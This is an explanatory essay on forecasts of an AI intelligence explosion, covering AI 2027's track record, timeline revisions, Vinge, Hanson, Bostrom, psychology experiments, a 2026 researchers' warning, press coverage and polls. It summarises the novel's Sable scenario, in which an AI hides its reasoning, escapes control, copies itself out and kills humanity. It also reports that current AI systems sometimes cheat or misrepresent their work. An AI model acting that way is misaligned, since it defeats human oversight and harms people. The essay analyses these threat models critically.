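The AI 2027 team made concrete predictions so that people could check them. It compares its detailed scenario with events as they happen, then lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

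| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a programming test (SWE-bench Verified) by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | about four months, by one index |
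| China merges its AI projects from mid-2026 | no sign of this by August |

The overall grade depends on how one combines the results. Averaging by category gave Lifland and Kokotajlo 58% to 66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the second method weighted that category heavily. The grade for time horizons was also ambiguous, because the graph the team had published contained a mistake. AI had progressed at 66% of the pace on the published curve, but 104% of the pace on a typical curve from the model itself.

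The worst prediction in August was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, as measured by a survey. The team suspected it had chosen a poor survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* answered that forecasters mostly meet people who are interested in AI. Carroll studied the same shortcut, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is a poor measure.

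People without a stake in the project can check it too. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a page for each prediction, listing the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict. AI agents collect the evidence, and the site's owner approves every status change.

Naam compared the scenario with the companies' internal data and found a much larger gap. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 114 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, as they did in Naam's comparison with METR's trend, but that can't easily explain a factor of 100. The scenario may have been roughly right about test scores and revenue while exaggerating how much AI could do in an ordinary office.

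Even if *AI 2027*'s predictions proved accurate through 2026, that would be little evidence about the explosion itself. The scenario warns that its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that its uncertainty grows sharply afterwards, when AI begins to drive its own progress. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly or quickly. In the ten-step example, a story whose first three steps have come true still has only a 21% chance of being right about the other seven. Early success should raise confidence in the later steps only if predicting both takes the same skill or both have the same causes.

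### Moving dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept changing their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
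| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo was impressed that three methods gave nearly the same date. Each extrapolated a different measure: METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. But the team had chosen the settings for all three, and acknowledged in a note that it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views.

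The largest change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a speed reached about five months earlier than in the story. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. This is harder to achieve than the milestone in the table. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given AI that could replace the whole staff an even chance of arriving before 2029.

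An uncertain measurement changed their minds. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. If that share applies multiplicatively, AI alone sped up the pace by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But Lorica notes that the overall speedup falls from 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and the same share would then give a factor of only 1.3. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

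Lifland and colleagues' methods gave dates more than a year apart. Extending reports of how much AI helps employees gave mid-2028, and extending the recent pace of progress gave the summer or autumn of 2027. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling could contain mistakes.

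*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions, shows that many other people reconsidered their forecasts after METR's report, while many sceptics did not. *AI 2027* is useful as a yardstick, but it makes one continuation more vivid than the others. Someone who already has the scenario's next twelve months in mind will find it easier to imagine the acceleration as the start of an explosion than as a single boost.

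### Sable and fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that discussions of AI kept starting from films such as *The Terminator*, as if they were historical cases. This can do harm even when nobody believes the film is true, because people start from its events and adjust, and they neglect possibilities that no film has shown. A storyteller also has to decide what happens, and can't give a probability or admit ignorance as a forecaster can.

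Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on difficult mathematical problems. Sable reasons partly in a form that people can't read and concludes that it should escape human control. It copies itself outside the company, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases a virus that causes cancer. People give AI more and more computing power to search for cures, which helps Sable become superintelligent, and humanity dies out.

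Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome better than the events leading to it, much as a beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but can't predict its moves. They don't claim that events will follow their story. On their view, the ten-step calculation doesn't apply, because blocking one of Sable's plans would only lead it to try another. The story is for readers who accept that a superintelligent machine might want to harm them but can't see how it could do so without hands.

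The comparison with chess makes sense only once the AI is far stronger than its opponents. It can't show that an AI will become that strong, or how quickly. People have measured the strength of chess programs over many games, while Sable's abilities are invented to fit the plot. A reader who finishes the book convinced that AI could jump so far ahead overnight got that belief from the story's premise, and needs other evidence for it.

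## How far can people imagine a world after superintelligence?

The story of Sable ends in human extinction, so Yudkowsky and Soares never have to describe how people would live alongside a superintelligence. Many people call such a world unimaginable. They may mean that nobody can predict it, that nobody would understand it even if they saw it, or only that it is hard to picture.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Next week's lottery numbers are unpredictable but easy to understand. Hardly anyone can picture a cube in four dimensions, yet a short calculation shows it has 16 corners. A dog may know when its owner will be home from the office without knowing what an office is.

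### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge came to the subject through a story he couldn't write. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised by a computer. The obvious sequel would have been about a human whose intelligence is raised the same way. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge recalling that he once tried to write something like this and that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

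A fictional character can't think of a plan that its author hasn't thought of. Vinge listed some ways around this, such as keeping the superhuman character offstage or showing it as a child, as senile or in disguise. An author can also plant useful objects in earlier chapters, or decide that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took its author months. But Niven still found superhuman characters very hard to write, and Arbital concludes that a faster mind is easier to portray than a better one.

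This may be why so many pictures of superintelligence rely on speed. The people in Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars are Einsteins with a great deal of time, and Amodei's country of geniuses also relies partly on fast thinking. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and thought most speculation stopped there. He doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would give it any human insight, and Urban makes a similar point about a chimpanzee.

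In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. After that, he argued, our current models of the world would no longer apply. He said science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they try to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

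A 2007 note Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls Vinge's view the "Event Horizon" school, though Vinge's essay never mentions a horizon. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nobody outside can see past it. Altman also used the term "event horizon" in *The Gentle Singularity*.

Yudkowsky's note separates a modest version of the view from a strong one. In the modest version, the future will be much stranger than most science fiction, because human brains will no longer be the source of all progress. In the strong version, the future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what that mind would do. People who accept the strong version can't consistently extend Kurzweil's charts to 2099 or say that AI will keep improving itself until it reaches physical limits, because both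 are predictions.

Vinge himself didn't keep to the strong version. The 1993 essay describes minds that share thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He was more careful in his fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, an expanded version of the essay, Vinge (2013) admits that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines away from their plots. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics allow such minds only in the outer parts of the galaxy. He set the next novel about 30,000 years earlier, before computers became sentient. According to Salon (1999), he felt that the pace of real events had forced him to do this.

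A novelist has to invent particular plans and conversations, and Vinge's experience is good evidence that nobody can do this well for a much more intelligent mind. A forecaster often needs less detail.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Long before he compared Sable to a chess program, Yudkowsky used a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so for either player he would have guessed whichever move looked best to him. Yet he expected Kasparov to win. He could infer almost nothing about the moves from that belief, but a loss or a draw for Kasparov would prove it wrong.

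The expected win doesn't come from adding up guesses about the moves. Suppose a spectator writes down how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a machine then picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's. But if the spectator unknowingly gives blunders a 10% chance at each turn, the probability that the machine gets through 40 moves without one is

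0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

Kasparov would avoid nearly all of these blunders because he chooses his moves to win. Someone who knows that Kasparov is trying to win, and that he is good at chess, can predict that he will win without knowing which moves he will make.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can drive and plan well enough, and knows the city.

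Of these, a superintelligence's goals are the hardest to know. The rules of chess define winning, whereas a future AI could have any of a great many goals, including ones its developers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that some predictions are still possible, because energy, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. Similarly, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. But this reasoning gives only a rough outline. It suggests that a superintelligence would gather resources, but not what it would do with them or whether people would like the result.

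Some things would also be impossible for any mind to predict, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than guesses based on historical averages. A superintelligence would have little advantage over people at tasks that depend on such forecasts.

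However, chaos limits control less than it limits prediction. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at that temperature without forecasting the weather, because it responds to changes as they happen. People can therefore predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat fails only if the weather is too cold for the heater or changes too fast for it. A superintelligence could steer events similarly, as long as it could observe them and act in time.

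In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines showing someone from the 11th century a drawing of an air conditioner. That person could see why running cool river water over surfaces would cool a house, but the drawing would look useless to them because they wouldn't know the physics that makes the machine work. Similarly, people might see a superintelligence's plan in full and not recognise that it would succeed.

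But the 11th-century householder could learn the missing facts, and could feel the room getting cooler as soon as someone switched the machine on. Vinge made a stronger claim when he compared people to dogs, that no amount of explanation would let them understand. Hanson objected, much as Vinding did to Urban's staircase, that people can handle abstract ideas, while dogs and goldfish can't. He added that groups of people already run systems too complicated for any one member to understand.

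Understanding also comes in degrees. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any flat map, a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understood the strategy of the proof, but nobody could hold all the cases in mind. People might understand a world run by superintelligence in a similar way, knowing the main principles but having to trust machines about the details. Nobody knows whether they could, since nobody has met a mind as far above people as people are above dogs.

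### Two attempts at description

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tries to predict the broad features of a strange future world. He assumes that brain emulations, or ems, arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, then uses ordinary economics, physics and social science to work out how the ems would live.

His argument about wages shows the method. A company can copy an em as easily as a file. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy, and the extra workers push wages down until they barely cover that cost. Employers copy the most productive people most often, so most ems are copies of a few hundred humans. Humans can't compete for jobs and have to live on investments or charity.

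Hanson uses physics to predict where ems would live. He expects a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a person. People start to notice a delay of about a tenth of a second, so such an em would start to notice one of about a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time, light can make a round trip between two points 15 kilometres apart. Ems who want to talk without noticeable delays have to be closer together than that, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few very dense cities.

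Hanson's account is far more detailed than Vinge's wall would seem to allow, because he chose minds he already understands. Ems have human desires and habits because they are copies of human brains. Their age may last only a year or two, though a typical em would experience a thousand years or more. Hanson says much less about what comes next. AI has also taken a different path so far, and the systems that now do AI research are not emulations. Some of Hanson's arguments may still apply, since any worker that companies can copy cheaply could push wages down, but his descriptions of ems' friendships and family lives depend entirely on their human origins.

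Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely, shared the benefits and solved their main political problems, and then asks what would be left for anyone to do. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people without jobs could still exercise, shop, study or bring up children. But a drug might keep them fit without exercise, an AI might choose presents better than they could, and a machine might take better care of their children. Bostrom calls this further loss "deep redundancy" because even the things people do in their free time would become unnecessary.

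He thinks people could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and activities they value for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players of a game do, or keep promises and traditions that require them to act in person. If a father asked his daughter to look after his garden herself, she can't honour his wish by handing the job to a robot.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a world without scarcity, illness or the need for effort to ask which human purposes depend on them, much as a scientist isolates one factor in an experiment. He doesn't try to show that this world is likely. Hanson and Bostrom both make progress by making an assumption about the part that would be hardest to predict. Hanson assumes that the minds are human, and Bostrom assumes that the AI does what people want.

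### Trying to picture an unfamiliar illness

Most people who judge whether superintelligence will arrive don't build a model like Hanson's. They may try to picture the result, fail, and take this as a sign that it won't happen. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a 1985 experiment, the basis for their chapter *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012). The studies of election winners and cable television used events that were easy to imagine, but Sherman and colleagues also tested one that was hard to imagine.

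In one experiment, researchers told 120 female students that an illness was spreading on their campus. In one version it caused low energy, aching muscles and severe headaches, which most people have had. In the other it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read about the illness, while others also tried to imagine having it. Compared with only reading, imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the illness, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it was less likely.

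In both cases, the students judged how likely an event was by how easily they could picture its effects, but liver inflammation is no less likely because its symptoms are hard to imagine. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive because the world after it seems hard to picture would be making the same mistake.

The experiment was small and used a single invented disease. Related research gives the general idea more support. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, although they had listed more examples, apparently because the last few were hard to recall. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined many later studies of this kind and found that the sense of ease or difficulty explained part of the effect.

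It is less clear what this means for superintelligence, because the students knew nothing else about the disease, whereas people who think about AI can draw on films, news and their own experience. Films may make superintelligence too easy to picture by showing an army of robots instead of something unfamiliar. The bias could then raise people's estimates instead of lowering them. Meikle's results also suggest that a lack of clear images doesn't always cause disbelief.

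### Does distance make thinking abstract?

People's ideas about superintelligence may also be vague because it seems far away. Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, proposes that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or socially remote. For example, someone might think about love and celebration when a wedding is a year away, but about what to wear when it is tomorrow. If the theory is right, people who believe superintelligence is decades away will think about it in general terms such as "progress" or "danger", and more specifically as it gets closer.

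In 1998, Liberman and Trope tested whether people think more abstractly about events further in the future. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, and the difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations.

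Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment and three similar ones across 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions.

| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original effect | Effect in 78 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | a nearby or distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
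| Likelihood | a 95% or 5% chance | no direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | a similar or dissimilar person | no direct original | −0.27 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number fits the theory. Only the effect of time was positive and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 when they imagined next year and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow. A study would need almost 5,000 participants to detect a difference that small reliably, and the median earlier study had 70. The negative social result came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and people may have wanted to describe someone like themselves more favourably. The effect disappeared when Calderon and colleagues allowed for this.

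With the same correction, the results for time support the theory slightly more. For activities whose two descriptions were equally pleasant, imagining them happening next year raised the odds of choosing the abstract description by about 25%, still a modest effect. A commentary in defence of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the weak results to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a reanalysis and a new study that do find an effect of time. About a fifth of participants in the time experiment couldn't say afterwards when the activities were supposed to happen, but leaving them out didn't change the estimate, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

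Distance in time may therefore make thinking a little more abstract, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that this is why people's ideas about superintelligence are so vague. The experiments also concern familiar activities. Someone who imagines locking a door next year can easily picture the key and the lock, because they have locked doors many times. Nobody has details like these for a world after superintelligence, whether they expect it in two years or fifty. Forecasts that it will arrive sooner are unlikely, on their own, to give people a clearer picture.

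### Gadgets, paradise and extinction

People who can't picture a world after superintelligence often imagine today's world with better gadgets. In the American cartoon *The Jetsons* (1962), a family of the 2060s has a flying car and a robot maid, but people still run everything, and the father commutes to an office and works for an irritable boss. This picture leaves out superintelligence, which would be able to run the company, design its products and advise the government. The job, the boss and the office are therefore the parts most likely to change. The picture can still be a good guide to a short period in which institutions adapt slowly.

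The second substitute is paradise, usually imagined as a world without today's problems, where nobody is ill, poor or obliged to work. George Orwell wrote in 1943 that people can hardly describe happiness except as relief from something. This picture of paradise leaves out who controls the machines, how people get there and what they do all day. *Deep Utopia* shows how hard the last question is to answer, even if the others are solved.

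Vinge thought that living forever would be a problem too. In an interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he argued that a mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, while one that grew a million times larger would resemble its original self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg. He said this was "beginning to sound like death again", but his interviewer, Kevin Kelly, thought it sounded more like birth. Whether the person has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and people who picture paradise assume an answer to that question.

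Extinction is the easiest outcome to describe, because the writer doesn't have to explain how anyone lives afterwards. That makes it vivid, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely. Focusing on extinction also hides outcomes in which people survive but lose power, or in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and imagined human-like minds serving as components of larger ones, so devoted to their task that they would be considered mentally ill today.

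These substitutes can distort judgments of speed as well as scale. Someone who pictures better gadgets will expect change at the pace people buy new products. Paradise and extinction are end states, so people who picture them often skip the years before them, when most decisions about AI would have to be made.

### Does "unimaginable" call for caution?

If nobody can know anything about the results of superintelligence, nobody can know that caution would improve them. Complete unpredictability is therefore not a reason to avoid building superintelligence, though some people treat the difficulty of imagining it as one. Bostrom made a similar objection to Vinge, pointing out that people who believed the outcome was completely unpredictable would have no reason to try to influence it.

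A better argument for caution starts from what people do know. A superintelligence would be powerful, its goals might differ from those of its developers, and some results, such as extinction, would be permanent. Waiting leaves people able to go ahead later, but it does harm too, including deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. How much caution is justified therefore depends on how likely and how bad the permanent outcomes are, which people can't judge from how hard those outcomes are to picture. The kind of uncertainty matters more. A passenger who doesn't know the route can relax if the driver is certainly going to the airport, but not if the driver might be going somewhere else.

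Others see the same difficulty as a reason to ignore the subject. A post on the economics site Econlib accepts that people can imagine a mind that keeps making itself smarter, but dismisses the idea as boring, partly on the grounds that people learn about the world better by observing than by imagining. This is sound advice when there is time to observe. Forecasters trying to picture the internet in 1960 would have got most of it wrong, and people did better by responding to it as it developed.

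How well people could learn about superintelligence by observing it depends on the speed of takeoff. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which lasts decades or more than a century, with a hard one, which is over in a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff would leave time to observe and learn. Three hundred hours is less than two weeks, so in a hard takeoff people would have to rely on what they had worked out and prepared beforehand.

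## Which accounts have reached the public, and what does the public expect?

Governments and voters would have to prepare for a hard takeoff, but few of them have read Good or Vinge. Most people know the idea from films, essays, videos and news reports. Each retelling brought it to a larger audience, usually by dropping a condition or merging claims that specialists keep apart. Polls from late 2026 show that most Americans are worried about AI, but show much less about how fast people expect it to improve.

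### How the idea spread

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about an approaching singularity in human history. The digital humanities lecturer O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, summarises this as a prediction that machines would improve their own design. But Ulam mentioned only accelerating technological progress and its effect on human life, so the self-improving machines are a later addition.

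In 1965, Good described machines that could set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't work out how long it would take. Vinge added a deadline and claimed that nobody could predict what would come after it. Kurzweil's books presented the same future as the next stage of a smooth trend in computing. People came to use "the singularity" for all of these accounts, although Kurzweil's extrapolation conflicts with Vinge's claim that the future can't be predicted past that point.

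Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the possible routes to superintelligence, the ways it could go wrong and the methods of controlling it. O'Sullivan thinks this orderly treatment made even wild speculation look scientific and brought it from obscure blogs into respectable discussion. The book became required reading in Silicon Valley, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His tweet mentioned the danger but not the book's routes, speeds or doubts. It also compared AI to a weapon, which does nothing until someone uses it, while Bostrom's main concern was a machine that acts on its own goals.

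A year later, Urban's essay explained the same material with drawings of stick figures and staircases. Guan (2015) called the essay "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Urban's essay gave exact numbers for things nobody can measure, such as a machine that climbs four steps of intelligence every second. Newcomers could not easily tell which numbers were only illustrations.

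The institute's own explainer, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), simplifies differently. It lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing human intelligence, but none of these names would fit if machines surpassed people slowly, through human research alone.

The popular works of 2025 were mostly stories. *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book replaced general arguments with companies, dates and characters. In 2024, Rational Animations turned Yudkowsky's tale of the flickering stars into a video. A vice president read *AI 2027*, but the reach of these works is hard to measure, because view counts and sales figures don't measure how many people finished a work or believed it.

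For many people the main source is probably still *The Terminator*. In a reply to a critic, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that when he tells ride-share drivers he works on AI, half of them answer, "Oh, like Skynet!" Skynet is the military computer that turns on humanity in the films. In *Terminator 2* (1991) it goes online on 4 August, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August, a takeoff of 25 days, though audiences may not remember the timeline. Yudkowsky correctly replied that popular impressions have no bearing on whether an explosion is possible, but they do affect what people expect.

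### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published the warning from GovAI containing Anthropic's figure of 26%. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped found modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

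They claim that if AI takes over AI research, improvements in software alone could set off an explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for this but are probably approaching it. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The best systems can also complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take experts seconds in 2023. But these systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

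The paper estimates how many researchers AI could replace by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On research tasks that would take a person a working day, models produced about 500,000 tokens per task. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Hinton and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

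Their most quotable figure is that a year's progress could take five weeks. They use the two quantities from Ord's model, λ for the benefit of extra researchers and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Studies of three fields of AI research give averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling in the quality of AI software then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. With 4.5 months for the first doubling, nine doublings take

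4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The 17 months begin only once AI does all the research, and the calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. If λ − β were 0.2 instead of 0.39, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 31 months, and if it were zero or less, progress would never speed up this way. For two of the three research fields, the 90% uncertainty range for λ − β includes values below zero. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, so making a year's progress in five weeks would require much shorter training runs or repeated improvements to an existing model.

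GovAI's online summary is blunter than the paper. It leaves out the five weeks, but tells policymakers, "including heads of government", that they "urgently need to understand and prepare for this possibility". The paper suggests that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which the summary calls a "speed limit". Both recommend that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, that outside auditors work inside the companies, and that governments prepare emergency plans.

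### Retellings in the press and in politics

In the headline of *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 董 announced that a year of today's AI progress might soon take only five weeks. The article itself explains the assumptions and most of the obstacles, but its list of four obstacles omits research tasks that are hard to automate.

Other retellings made the claims sound more certain. In South Korea, 정 (2026) wrote in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the researchers thought AI could automate most months-long research projects within two years. The paper gives mid-2028 as the result of "some tentative extrapolations". For the American news site Axios, Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, but explained further down that the researchers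 consider it far from certain. Stan kept both the "could" and the "tentative". Anyone who read any of these articles carefully would have learned that the outcome was uncertain, but people who saw only the headlines got a threat or a number without its conditions.

Politicians and company leaders were using similar language by then. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump was resisting one because he feared China would gain an advantage.

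On 17 October, Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid and significant change. When he published the speech, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Three weeks earlier he had put his name to a paper that placed AI below the threshold for an explosion. The statements are compatible if "singularity" means something broader than an explosion. Clark was referring to AI that works at the frontier of human science, but his listeners may not have noticed the difference.

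In a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be near a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. Fermi's pile had a tipping point at k = 1, but the equivalent for AI may be hard to recognise. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Hinton and colleagues admit in a note that an explosion is hard to define precisely.

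### What the polls asked

Several polls in September and October 2026 asked American adults about AI in general. The first row below comes from the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October. The other rows come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| The speed of AI development | too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
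| Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| The greater worry for humanity | people using AI to do harm 52%, autonomous AI agents 33% |
| What US companies should do about powerful AI | stop until someone can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down 47% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that most people in a Politico poll, also from September, thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk, which does not imply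 that they were terrified, as Landymore's title says.

These answers are weak evidence of how fast people expect AI to advance. Someone who answers "too fast" is judging the present pace and may not expect it to increase. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on his interstate highway. He feared for his job, which he could lose to ordinary progress. Conversely, someone who expects superintelligence next year and welcomes it might answer "about right" or even "too slow".

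The question about survival has a similar problem. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance within a century could reasonably be very concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it. The answer also doesn't depend on whether AI causes extinction through an intelligence explosion, a slow loss of control or a war.

None of these figures measures what share of the public expects an intelligence explosion. To find out, pollsters would have to ask whether progress will speed up, for example whether AI will improve more in the next two years than in the last two. They would also have to ask whether AI systems will design their successors with little human help, because people could expect faster progress from higher spending alone. Any question about superintelligence would need to define the term, or some people would answer with Skynet in mind and others with a better chatbot in mind.

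Whether a survey asked for dates or amounts would also affect the answers, as it did with the Swiss students. Meikle's survey of lay people took place before ChatGPT's release and asked only for dates. It covered AI only up to roughly human level, where an explosion might begin.

Americans have clear views about what governments should do about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People can hold these views without expecting an intelligence explosion, so rising support for regulation is poor evidence that more of them expect one.

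### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence?

Some critics think the public debate is about the wrong subject. In a December essay in Noema (2025), O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI. In this account, the companies' leaders issue the loudest warnings about superintelligence while racing to create it, and so present themselves as humanity's guardians, who need enormous investment and should be free from ordinary regulation.

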